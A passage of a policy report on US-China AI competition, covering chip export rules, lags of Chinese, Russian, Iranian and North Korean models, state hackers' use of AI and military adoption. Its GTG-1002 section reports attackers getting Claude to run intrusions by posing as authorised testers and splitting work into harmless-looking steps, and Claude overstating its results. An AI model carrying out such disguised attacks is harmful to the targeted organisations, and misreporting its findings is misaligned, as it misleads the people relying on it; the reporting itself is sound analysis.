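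On 16 November BIS issued a rule on renting computing power and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain other countries. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA.

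That limit rules out frontier training. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and the rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies. A developer might still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected sites. This could work for answering users' questions but would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training.

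Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. Beijing called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect its interests.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

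The best evidence so far of harm to Chinese developers comes from a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. Tom's Hardware blamed reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source partly attributed the delay to American defences against distillation and cited the new chip rule only as a reason for further delay, into early 2027 or later.

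The dates also make the rule an unlikely cause of the original delay. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. But suppliers may have cut Chinese customers off sooner to be safe. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Bloomberg has reported spare capacity in Asian data centres since the crackdown.

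Moonshot is more exposed because it trains mainly on rented computing power and prefers foreign providers. It releases a major model about every six months, but a person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all foreign capacity. That person thought Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule's threshold applies there too.

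These claims come from unnamed people, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate or play down its problems. Moonshot was also estimating the effect of losing access completely, which hasn't happened.

Tom's Hardware doesn't explain its estimate that the overall lag could reach nine months, but the figure is plausible. A developer's newest flagship is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. If each Moonshot model still came as close to the frontier at release, the longer interval would increase the company's average lag from about six months to nine. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gap with their own releases. In the simple model of two countries, a complete freeze in China's supply of computing power would also lengthen a six-month lag to nine months in about half a year.

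### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls point to the weakness of Huawei's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI has almost the same estimate for 2027, though both rely on Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Without them, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer. Huawei presented a faster schedule in September, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

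Chinese developers' choices also suggest that Chinese chips are not as good as Nvidia's. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Moonshot rents chips abroad, which it probably would not do if those at home were as good.

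Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. It also reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia. Each developer that tunes a model for Huawei's chips finds faults and improves Huawei's software, which makes the work easier for the next developer. Geopolitechs argues that Chinese customers will eventually be so used to domestic suppliers that Nvidia couldn't return even if Washington lifted the controls.

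Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese chips have improved a lot since DeepSeek's failure.

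Huawei's sales are weaker evidence than they seem, because Beijing also steers buyers towards domestic chips, and did so even when Washington was willing to license the H200. The controls may have convinced Beijing that it couldn't depend on American suppliers, but lifting the controls now might not bring Nvidia's customers back. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because domestic orders exceed supply.

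Critics also argue that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more efficient. The shortage does give them a reason to be, but when DeepSeek publishes an efficient method, American companies can use it on far more chips. Such methods help China relative to the United States only if Chinese developers keep them secret or if they suit weak chips especially well.

The past four years can't settle the argument over chip controls, because the controls have been widely evaded. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power and its developers could rent more abroad, China's fairly steady lag since 2025 reflects loose controls and is weak evidence of how it would do under tight ones.

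Both sides may be right about different periods and different controls. A ban on selling finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while bans on memory and lithography machines limit how many of them Huawei can serve. For the next two or three years, the limits on Huawei's supply look like the stronger effect, and tighter limits on renting chips should add to it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times China's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, although Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead in speed. Even in an optimistic case for Huawei, its output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If it does build them, Huawei will already have the customers and software it gained while Nvidia was shut out.

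## Russia, Iran and North Korea

No developer in Russia, Iran or North Korea comes close to the American frontier, but people there can download the best Chinese open-weight models. Each country therefore has a maker's lag, which is how far its own developers trail American ones, and a user's lag, which is how far the best model its people can obtain trails the American frontier.

Suppose a state's own developers are 12 months behind the American frontier, and a Chinese company is five months behind when it launches a model. The company publishes the weights two weeks later, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The state then has a maker's lag of 12 months but a user's lag of only five and a half. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the user's lag would grow by a month every month. After six and a half months it would reach 12 and stop growing, because the state's own models would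 be as good as the last one it had downloaded.

### Russian models

Russia's two main developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, and Yandex, a search company that makes Alice AI. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were "the same half-year" behind American ones, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*. In June he had put the gap with China at six to eight months, according to RIA Novosti's *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026). Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI work, also estimated that Russian models were six months behind China's and about 12 months behind the best American ones, in an October interview with Vesti, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*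 (2026).

Sber's own test results suggest that its models are at least a year behind American ones. Sber reports that *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, a model with 432 billion weights, averages 60.1 over 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. On Epoch's index, V3.2 is about level with American models from March and April 2025. Sber's page for GigaChat also includes a model from the DeepSeek V4 series, which dates from April 2026, so GigaChat 3.5 probably reached this level at least a year after the American models did.

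GigaChat is also weaker than its average score suggests at the work American developers now concentrate on. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, it scored 13.5 per cent and V3.2 scored 29.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, GigaChat scored 42.6 per cent, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 in CAISI's tests. The set-ups differed, and this version of GigaChat answers without reasoning at length first, but these differences probably do not explain all of the gap of about 33 points.

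Sber released GigaChat 4 in November. In its announcement, which appears in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*, Sber claims that the model ties with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks, at 87 points, and ranks first in Russian conversation. On agentic tasks, Sber reports only a 15-point improvement over the previous version and gives no scores for rivals. A tie would still leave Sber well short of the frontier, because V4.1 Flash was far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index in October.

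Independent results are scarce and less favorable. In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on Arena's Russian-language leaderboard, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Russia has its own benchmark, MERA, but GigaChat's own team submitted the entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra.

Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the same newspaper that Russia was "years behind" and could not catch up. He left after the invasion of Ukraine, and Gref has a bank's reputation to protect, so neither is impartial. They may also be answering different questions, Gref about current models and Podorozhnyy about Russia's ability to build better ones.

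### Russian weights and foreign ones

How much of this is Russian is disputed. In July, Gref claimed that only Sber had a fully domestic model and that Yandex had only trained Alibaba's Qwen models further. Yandex denied it, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026). *Alice AI Models by Yandex* (2026), from the model directory LLM Reference, gives an account between the two, in which Yandex started Alice AI from open-source weights and then ran its own full pre-training.

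Under a law that President Putin signed in July, a "sovereign" AI model must use only Russian data, infrastructure and components, while a "national" one may include foreign open-source parts. Until September only GigaChat fitted the stricter definition, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о разработке суверенной языковой модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*. The government won't start assigning the status until March 2027, so for now calling a model sovereign is a marketing claim.

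In September, Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it says it trained from scratch on 18 trillion tokens. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. In Yandex's own tests, it tied with a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics and scored higher on factual knowledge than a larger DeepSeek model, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026).

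Yandex's project was small by American standards. The main run trained a model with 3 billion active weights on 18 trillion tokens. At about six operations per active weight per token, that required roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4 took about 1,500 times as many. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s could complete Yandex's run in under two weeks. A Sber representative told Vedomosti that there are already plenty of compact models and that a country's place in the race depends on its flagships.

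Other Russian developers openly build on Chinese weights. *T-pro-it-1.0*, a Russian-language model from T-Bank, starts from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The first stage of its extra training used 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what Yandex used to train a model from scratch. Even GigaChat 3.5 uses a memory-saving method that DeepSeek published in 2024, though using a published method is different from using another model's weights.

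### Chips, electricity and emigration

Gref and Frolov blame the lag mainly on a lack of computing power. Gref told Sber's developer conference that the winner is whoever can run the most experiments in parallel, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. He also said that Chinese companies face practically no limits on capacity, but Moonshot and Z.ai do face such limits.

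Western sanctions force Russian companies to buy advanced chips through middlemen in other countries. Those chips come without the manufacturer's support, so a single fault can mean replacing a whole machine. Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*. New sites are waiting for electricity. The Moscow region was due to add 199 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 and will probably get 66, as Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC* reported, citing The Moscow Times.

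In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sber data centres that held about 11 per cent of Russia's capacity. One of them, in Sasovo, houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* in The New Indian Express. The companies have not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. Full repairs could take six months. If Yandex has lost the machines, its next model will be late, but the loss will barely affect a ministry that runs Kimi K3 on two servers elsewhere.

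People are harder to replace than servers, and about 100,000 IT specialists, some 10 per cent of the technology workforce, left Russia in 2022, according to The Times, as cited in Actualno's *Мразещият технологиите Путин доведе Русия до капитулация в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*. The number who could have built large models is unknown. Gref calls the Russian team "brilliant" and no worse than the American one, and training an 80-billion-weight model from scratch does take competent engineers.

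### What Russian users can obtain

Russian companies already act as though the lag in the models they can use matters more than the lag in the models Russia can build. They run Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers, according to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, and customers of the main Russian cloud platforms used foreign models, mostly Chinese, several times as much in 2026 as before. Many companies also still use American models, according to a New York Times report relayed by Glavcom in *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту* (2026).

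| Source of the model | Approximate lag behind released American models | What could end access |
|---|---|---|
| Sber's GigaChat | 12 months or more | Loss of chips or data centres |
| Chinese weights, downloaded | 5 to 6 months | Nothing for old models; Chinese companies could withhold new ones |
| American closed model, through a middleman or false account | None | The developer closes the account |

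Bloomberg's journalists similarly concluded in September that Russia was unlikely to build frontier models, according to Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026). They noted that it was turning to Chinese and Western open-weight models.

Formal cooperation with China seems to have helped Russia little so far. Putin ordered his government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI at the end of 2024, and a Sber executive told Reuters in February 2025 that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists. This cooperation has not visibly produced a leading model. Russia doesn't need an agreement with Beijing to download model weights, though it would need Chinese help to obtain chips in large numbers.

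In November 2026 Putin told a Moscow conference that Russia must not let itself be put where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). That danger does not apply to models whose weights Russia has already downloaded. He also argued that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. Russia lacks the latest generation, so he has an interest in saying this, but the claim is reasonable for tasks that a six-month-old model does well.

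### Iran and North Korea

Much less is known about Iran and North Korea. Most of Iran's public language models are small and adapted from foreign ones. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind on Meta's Llama 2 in 2024, and the Iranian company Part AI built Dorna on Llama 3. The base models had 7 or 8 billion weights, a small fraction of GigaChat's size. In March 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology, but no independent results place it near the frontier.

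Iran's known computing capacity is tiny. In 2021 the government unveiled Simorgh, a supercomputer at Amirkabir University, and announced a speed of 0.56 petaflops. If that is the usual high-precision figure for scientific computing, 8 to 16 H100s could match it. Iran may have imported better chips since then through the kind of middlemen Russia uses, and it would have good reason not to disclose them.

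Iran is stronger in research talent. About 3 per cent of the leading researchers whom MacroPolo, an American think tank, sampled from the 2019 NeurIPS conference had taken their first degree in Iran, a similar share to Israel's. That figure doesn't show how many of them stayed in Iran.

North Korea has published research on machine learning, but outsiders have no North Korean large language model to test. In a 2024 article for 38 North, a website on North Korean affairs, Hyuk Kim described research on wargame simulations and on monitoring nuclear reactors, some of it with foreign co-authors. State media footage from early 2025 showed staff at Kim Il Sung University's AI institute using ChatGPT. Daily NK, a Seoul outlet with sources inside the country, reported in spring 2025 that military intelligence was setting up a centre for AI-assisted hacking with about 90 specialists, a number nobody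 outside the country has confirmed.

North Korea can train programmers. A team from Kim Chaek University of Technology came eighth in the world's main university programming contest in 2019. The country also has money. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $40,000 each, that sum would buy more than 37,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, but UN sanctions ban exports of electrical equipment to North Korea. A compressed copy of Kimi K3, by contrast, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive.

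### What operators have done with foreign models

American developers' threat reports are the best evidence of how these states use AI. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, two of them Chinese and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, looked up satellite and radar technology. The Iranian and North Korean groups drafted deceptive emails and asked for help with code. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave them only "limited, incremental" help beyond existing tools.

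Google reached much the same view of Gemini in January 2025, when it reported that AI let such groups work faster and produce more but had not given them new kinds of attack. Iranians were the heaviest users. More than ten Iranian hacking groups had used Gemini, and Iran accounted for three-quarters of the use by propaganda operations. In August 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and comments about the American election. The operation seemed to have little influence, since most of the posts OpenAI found had attracted few or no likes.

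North Korea is the clearest case of operators using a model to supply skills they lacked. Its government places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, a scheme that earns $250 million to $600 million a year by a UN panel's estimate. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers used Claude to pass interviews and do the job, and seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. Previously the regime had to train such workers for years. A model several months behind the frontier would probably serve them almost as well, because the work is ordinary programming.

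Russian hackers have also used a Chinese open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-defence agency found malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, released eight months earlier, to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The agency linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. A programmer could have written the commands in advance, so the model added little to the hackers' abilities, though generating them on the spot may make the malware harder to recognise.

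The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut them off. If they had run a copy on their own server, Hugging Face would have had no record of their use, and the threat reports would have missed it. Google had found surprisingly little Russian use of Gemini and suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western platforms or running models themselves. How often a group appears in these reports therefore depends on how careless it is as well as how much it uses AI. In November 2025, Google described an Iranian group that had revealed the address of its own control server by pasting code into Gemini.

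Most of these cases also predate the spring 2026 jump in models' hacking ability. An operator who got spelling and scripting help from GPT-4 could get working exploits from GLM-5.3, at least some of the time. The limited help operators got from 2024 models is therefore poor evidence of how much late 2026 models can help them.

### Which states "adversaries" describes

Several US adversaries are catching up in using AI, but only China is catching up in developing it, so American officials' warnings that "adversaries" are catching up are accurate only about use. All six companies that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused of distillation are Chinese. On the evidence so far, if American developers slowed down by six months, only Chinese companies could overtake them, not Russian, Iranian or North Korean ones.

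How close the other three states are to frontier AI depends largely on what Chinese companies choose to publish. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek withheld the weights of their next models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, the lag for users in Russia would return towards Sber's lag of 12 months or more over about six months. Iran and North Korea, which have no equivalent of Sber, would keep falling behind unless they could get access to someone else's servers.

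## Whether a gap in models is a gap in military power

An army can't benefit from a new model until its staff can run it on their own networks and rely on the results. This preparation can take longer than the roughly six months by which Chinese developers trail American ones, so the country with the weaker model may still field a working system first.

### From a released model to a military capability

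Armed forces keep secret material on networks with no connection to the internet. Before they can use a model on such a network, someone has to install it on servers inside the network, and security officials have to approve it. Installing an open-weight model starts with copying a file, but the developer of a closed model has to agree to supply it and keep it running. In May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put the model on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, which still had to test and approve it.

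The model then needs the military's own data, such as patrol reports and radar tracks, in a form it can read. Engineers also have to connect it to the weapons or intelligence systems that will use its answers. Ships, aircraft and ground units often have different hardware and message formats, so a link built for one may not work for another.

Testing takes longest where a mistake could kill people. To be 95 per cent confident that a targeting system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 20 realistic trials a day, that takes five months. Soldiers then have to learn when to trust the system, and commanders have to decide who may act on its advice.

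These delays can outweigh a lag of seven months. If the American army takes 24 months to field a system built on a new model, and the Chinese army takes 12 months with an equal model released seven months later, the Chinese system enters service five months before the American one. But much of the delay comes from building the system the first time. Once both armies can put a new model into an existing system within a month, the American army regains its seven-month lead. A lead in models is therefore most useful to an army that has already built the system, and in uses that don't need thousands of new trials for each new model.

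### What China's military has asked for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to process large amounts of data, speed up decisions and make strikes more precise. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for tools to detect American ships and submarines, jam satellite signals and generate deepfakes, and one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the budgets were small, and many contractors had only three to six months to deliver.

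Later requests name commercial language models. The table combines examples from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* with notices that two House committees collected, which IANS described in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to adapt on an office network | GLM |
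| March 2025 | A training range for hacking, with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Modelling of electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
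| July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The May 2026 project required all four model families to work on an internal network with no internet access. Open weights make this much easier, because a PLA unit can install Kimi without asking Moonshot.

The May 2025 request also shows how far some military work is from the frontier. The laboratory wanted models with 70 billion and 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek's full R1 has 671 billion. To run them, it asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules forbid exporting to China. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American chips between 2023 and 2026, although Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes similar attempts dating to 2019.

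### Requests, prototypes and fielded systems

Contract awards are better evidence than requests for proposals, which show only that a unit wanted something. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 awards for 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. This looks like wide experimentation, though the top winners were still state-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA. The PLA may not publish every award, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of the 9,000 requests failed.

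Even an award doesn't show that the product worked. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well the systems performed or whether the PLA adopted them. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. But the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and Z.ai, and they did not say what the visitors discussed.

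The PLA may have been slow to buy one hacking range. The committees cite a 10 July notice for a range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same functions that a unit in Anhui province requested in March 2025. If the July notice dates from 2026 and concerns the same project, the PLA was still trying to buy the range 16 months after it first asked.

Research papers and patents are even further removed from use in combat. A Reuters review of more than 80 of them found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours,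 according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. That claim concerns speed in simulations and doesn't show that the system produces good plans.

### Complaints from Chinese military writers

Chinese military writers have been fairly frank about the obstacles to military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed them. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the armed forces still kept some data on paper. Others pointed out that China had little combat data to train AI on, having not fought a war for more than four decades, and that exercises were a poor substitute. They also worried about hacking, weak sensors and systems that couldn't explain their advice. A few mentioned a shortage of computing power or the need for Chinese-made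 chips, but almost all the experts were writing before the American chip controls of October 2022.

These articles also predate today's language models, which can translate or summarise a document without combat data. But complaints about trust have continued. In August 2025 researchers from the Joint Staff of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, described a "trust crisis" and resistance to AI within a traditional military system, according to Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*. In May 2026 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, complained that some units stored new equipment like treasure instead of using it, as Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng* reported. A month later the paper described models that alter facts to suit their users as a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against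 ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

PLA Daily also insists that human commanders must have the final say. In War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim, a professor in Japan, counted 45 articles making this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that rise reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, since the share of its AI articles making the point only rose from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent. Lim's more important argument is about Xi Jinping's purges, which have removed five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Officers who fear punishment may overstate how ready their units are, and a better model can't correct for reports that its users have falsified.

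### What American forces can use

American forces have had access to stronger models, and the wait for them has shortened. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir offered Claude on a network cleared for secret material, less than five months after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini, and later said it would add Grok and ChatGPT. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release.

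A dispute with Anthropic then threatened the Pentagon's use of Claude, the most established of these models. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk. A judge in California blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a parallel supply-chain-risk designation stand while it considered the case.

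Replacing a model that staff already rely on is slow. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commands used Claude during strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order banning it. In April Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview despite the ban. The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies for its classified networks that spring. But outsiders can't tell from these agreements which version of a model a unit has, and the Pentagon doesn't publish a list of what runs on those networks. An analyst with a secret clearance in late 2026 could be using a model several releases old.

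If the US military loses one supplier, that should do little to reduce model quality as long as others remain, since no model now stays in the lead for long. The larger burden is repeating the integration and testing. China's forces, by contrast, can install several good models freely, but all of them trail the American frontier.

Procurement may also slow the Americans down. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* reports that the CSET researchers argue the PLA experiments faster than the Pentagon's purchasing system allows. The comparison is uneven, because a three-month Chinese contract may produce only a prototype, whereas American forces have used Palantir's Maven system for targeting in operations.

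### GTG-1002

Chinese operators can also get around their country's lag by using an American model directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state.

The attackers chose the targets and told Claude they were security staff running authorised tests. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that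 didn't work or presenting public information as secret.

Security researchers criticised the report because Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware samples, that would let others check it. Some said they could not get such reliable work out of a model themselves and doubted that attackers could. Others noted that the group had mostly used common open-source tools, and that Anthropic benefits when people see its models as powerful. Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second.

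These objections weaken the claims about autonomy and Chinese sponsorship more than the claim that someone used Claude for the attacks, because Anthropic could see that use in its own records. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also easy to misread, since choosing whom to attack takes little time but matters more than running many automated scans.

In UK AISI's tests at the time, open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking, so the group had something to gain from using Claude. But using it also let an American company spot the campaign and close the accounts. A spy agency might accept that risk for a few weeks of espionage, but an army could not base a war plan on a service that its enemy can switch off.

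### Where an older model is enough

Much military work is routine, and a model from last year can already translate a radio message or summarise a maintenance log. When an older model gets a task right 98 per cent of the time, even a much better one can improve on it only slightly. On a weapon such as a small drone, the software has to be small whichever country built it, because the drone can't carry the ten H200 chips that Kimi K3 needs and an enemy can jam its link to a distant server.

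For these uses, an army with usable data, trained operators and enough drones and missiles to act on a model's output may well beat a less prepared army with a better model. If the PLA's main problems are falsified reports and officers who don't trust their equipment, closing a six-month gap in models wouldn't fix them.

### Where a few months can matter

Cyber operations skip most of the slow steps because the model works on software and produces software. If an operation takes ten weeks, nine of them spent finding flaws and writing exploits, a model that did this part ten times as fast would cut the whole operation to less than two weeks. In a ten-year missile programme with two years of design work, the same speed-up in design would still leave eight years of building and testing.

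Timing also matters more in hacking, because a flaw is useful only until someone repairs it. A model that can find flaws the other side's models miss gives its owner an advantage even if the rival catches up four months later, which is roughly how long GLM-5.3 took to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. An older model may be enough against weaker targets. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

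Intelligence analysis also needs no weapons trials. Small differences in reliability add up over a long investigation, as they do in a multi-stage exploit. Over 20 steps, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step finishes without error more than twice as often as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. An agency running such a model over millions of intercepted messages also needs many chips, which adds to the American advantage. But the better model helps less if analysts check each step or if the decisive message was never intercepted.

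A short lead in AI can have lasting effects in weapons research. If a model helps engineers find a better radar coating, the coating is still useful after a rival has built an equal model. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. No one outside the laboratories knows how much such models speed up weapons design, and a new design still has to be tested and manufactured before it changes the military balance.

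## What US officials have said about the lead, compared with the record

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that American AI executives and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. It named no policymaker and cited only one estimate, CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios may have been right about the mood in Washington, but its report doesn't show that any official understated how close China was. Testing that claim requires dated statements from the officials themselves.

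### Reactions to Kimi K3

David Sacks called Kimi K3 "concerning" the day after its launch. Sacks, an AI investor, no longer held the title of White House AI czar but still co-chaired the President's council of science and technology advisers. He wrote that the model led a front-end coding ranking and was "scoring at or near the frontier" on other tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Less than six weeks earlier, he had put the American lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

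Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on foreign models that "are stealing from our great companies", and a day later the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation, Quartz (2026) reported. According to Froman and McGuire, the White House also claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. In these statements, officials disputed that Moonshot deserves credit for the model but did not deny that it is good. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation charge and argued in the same statement that developers in both countries distil models.

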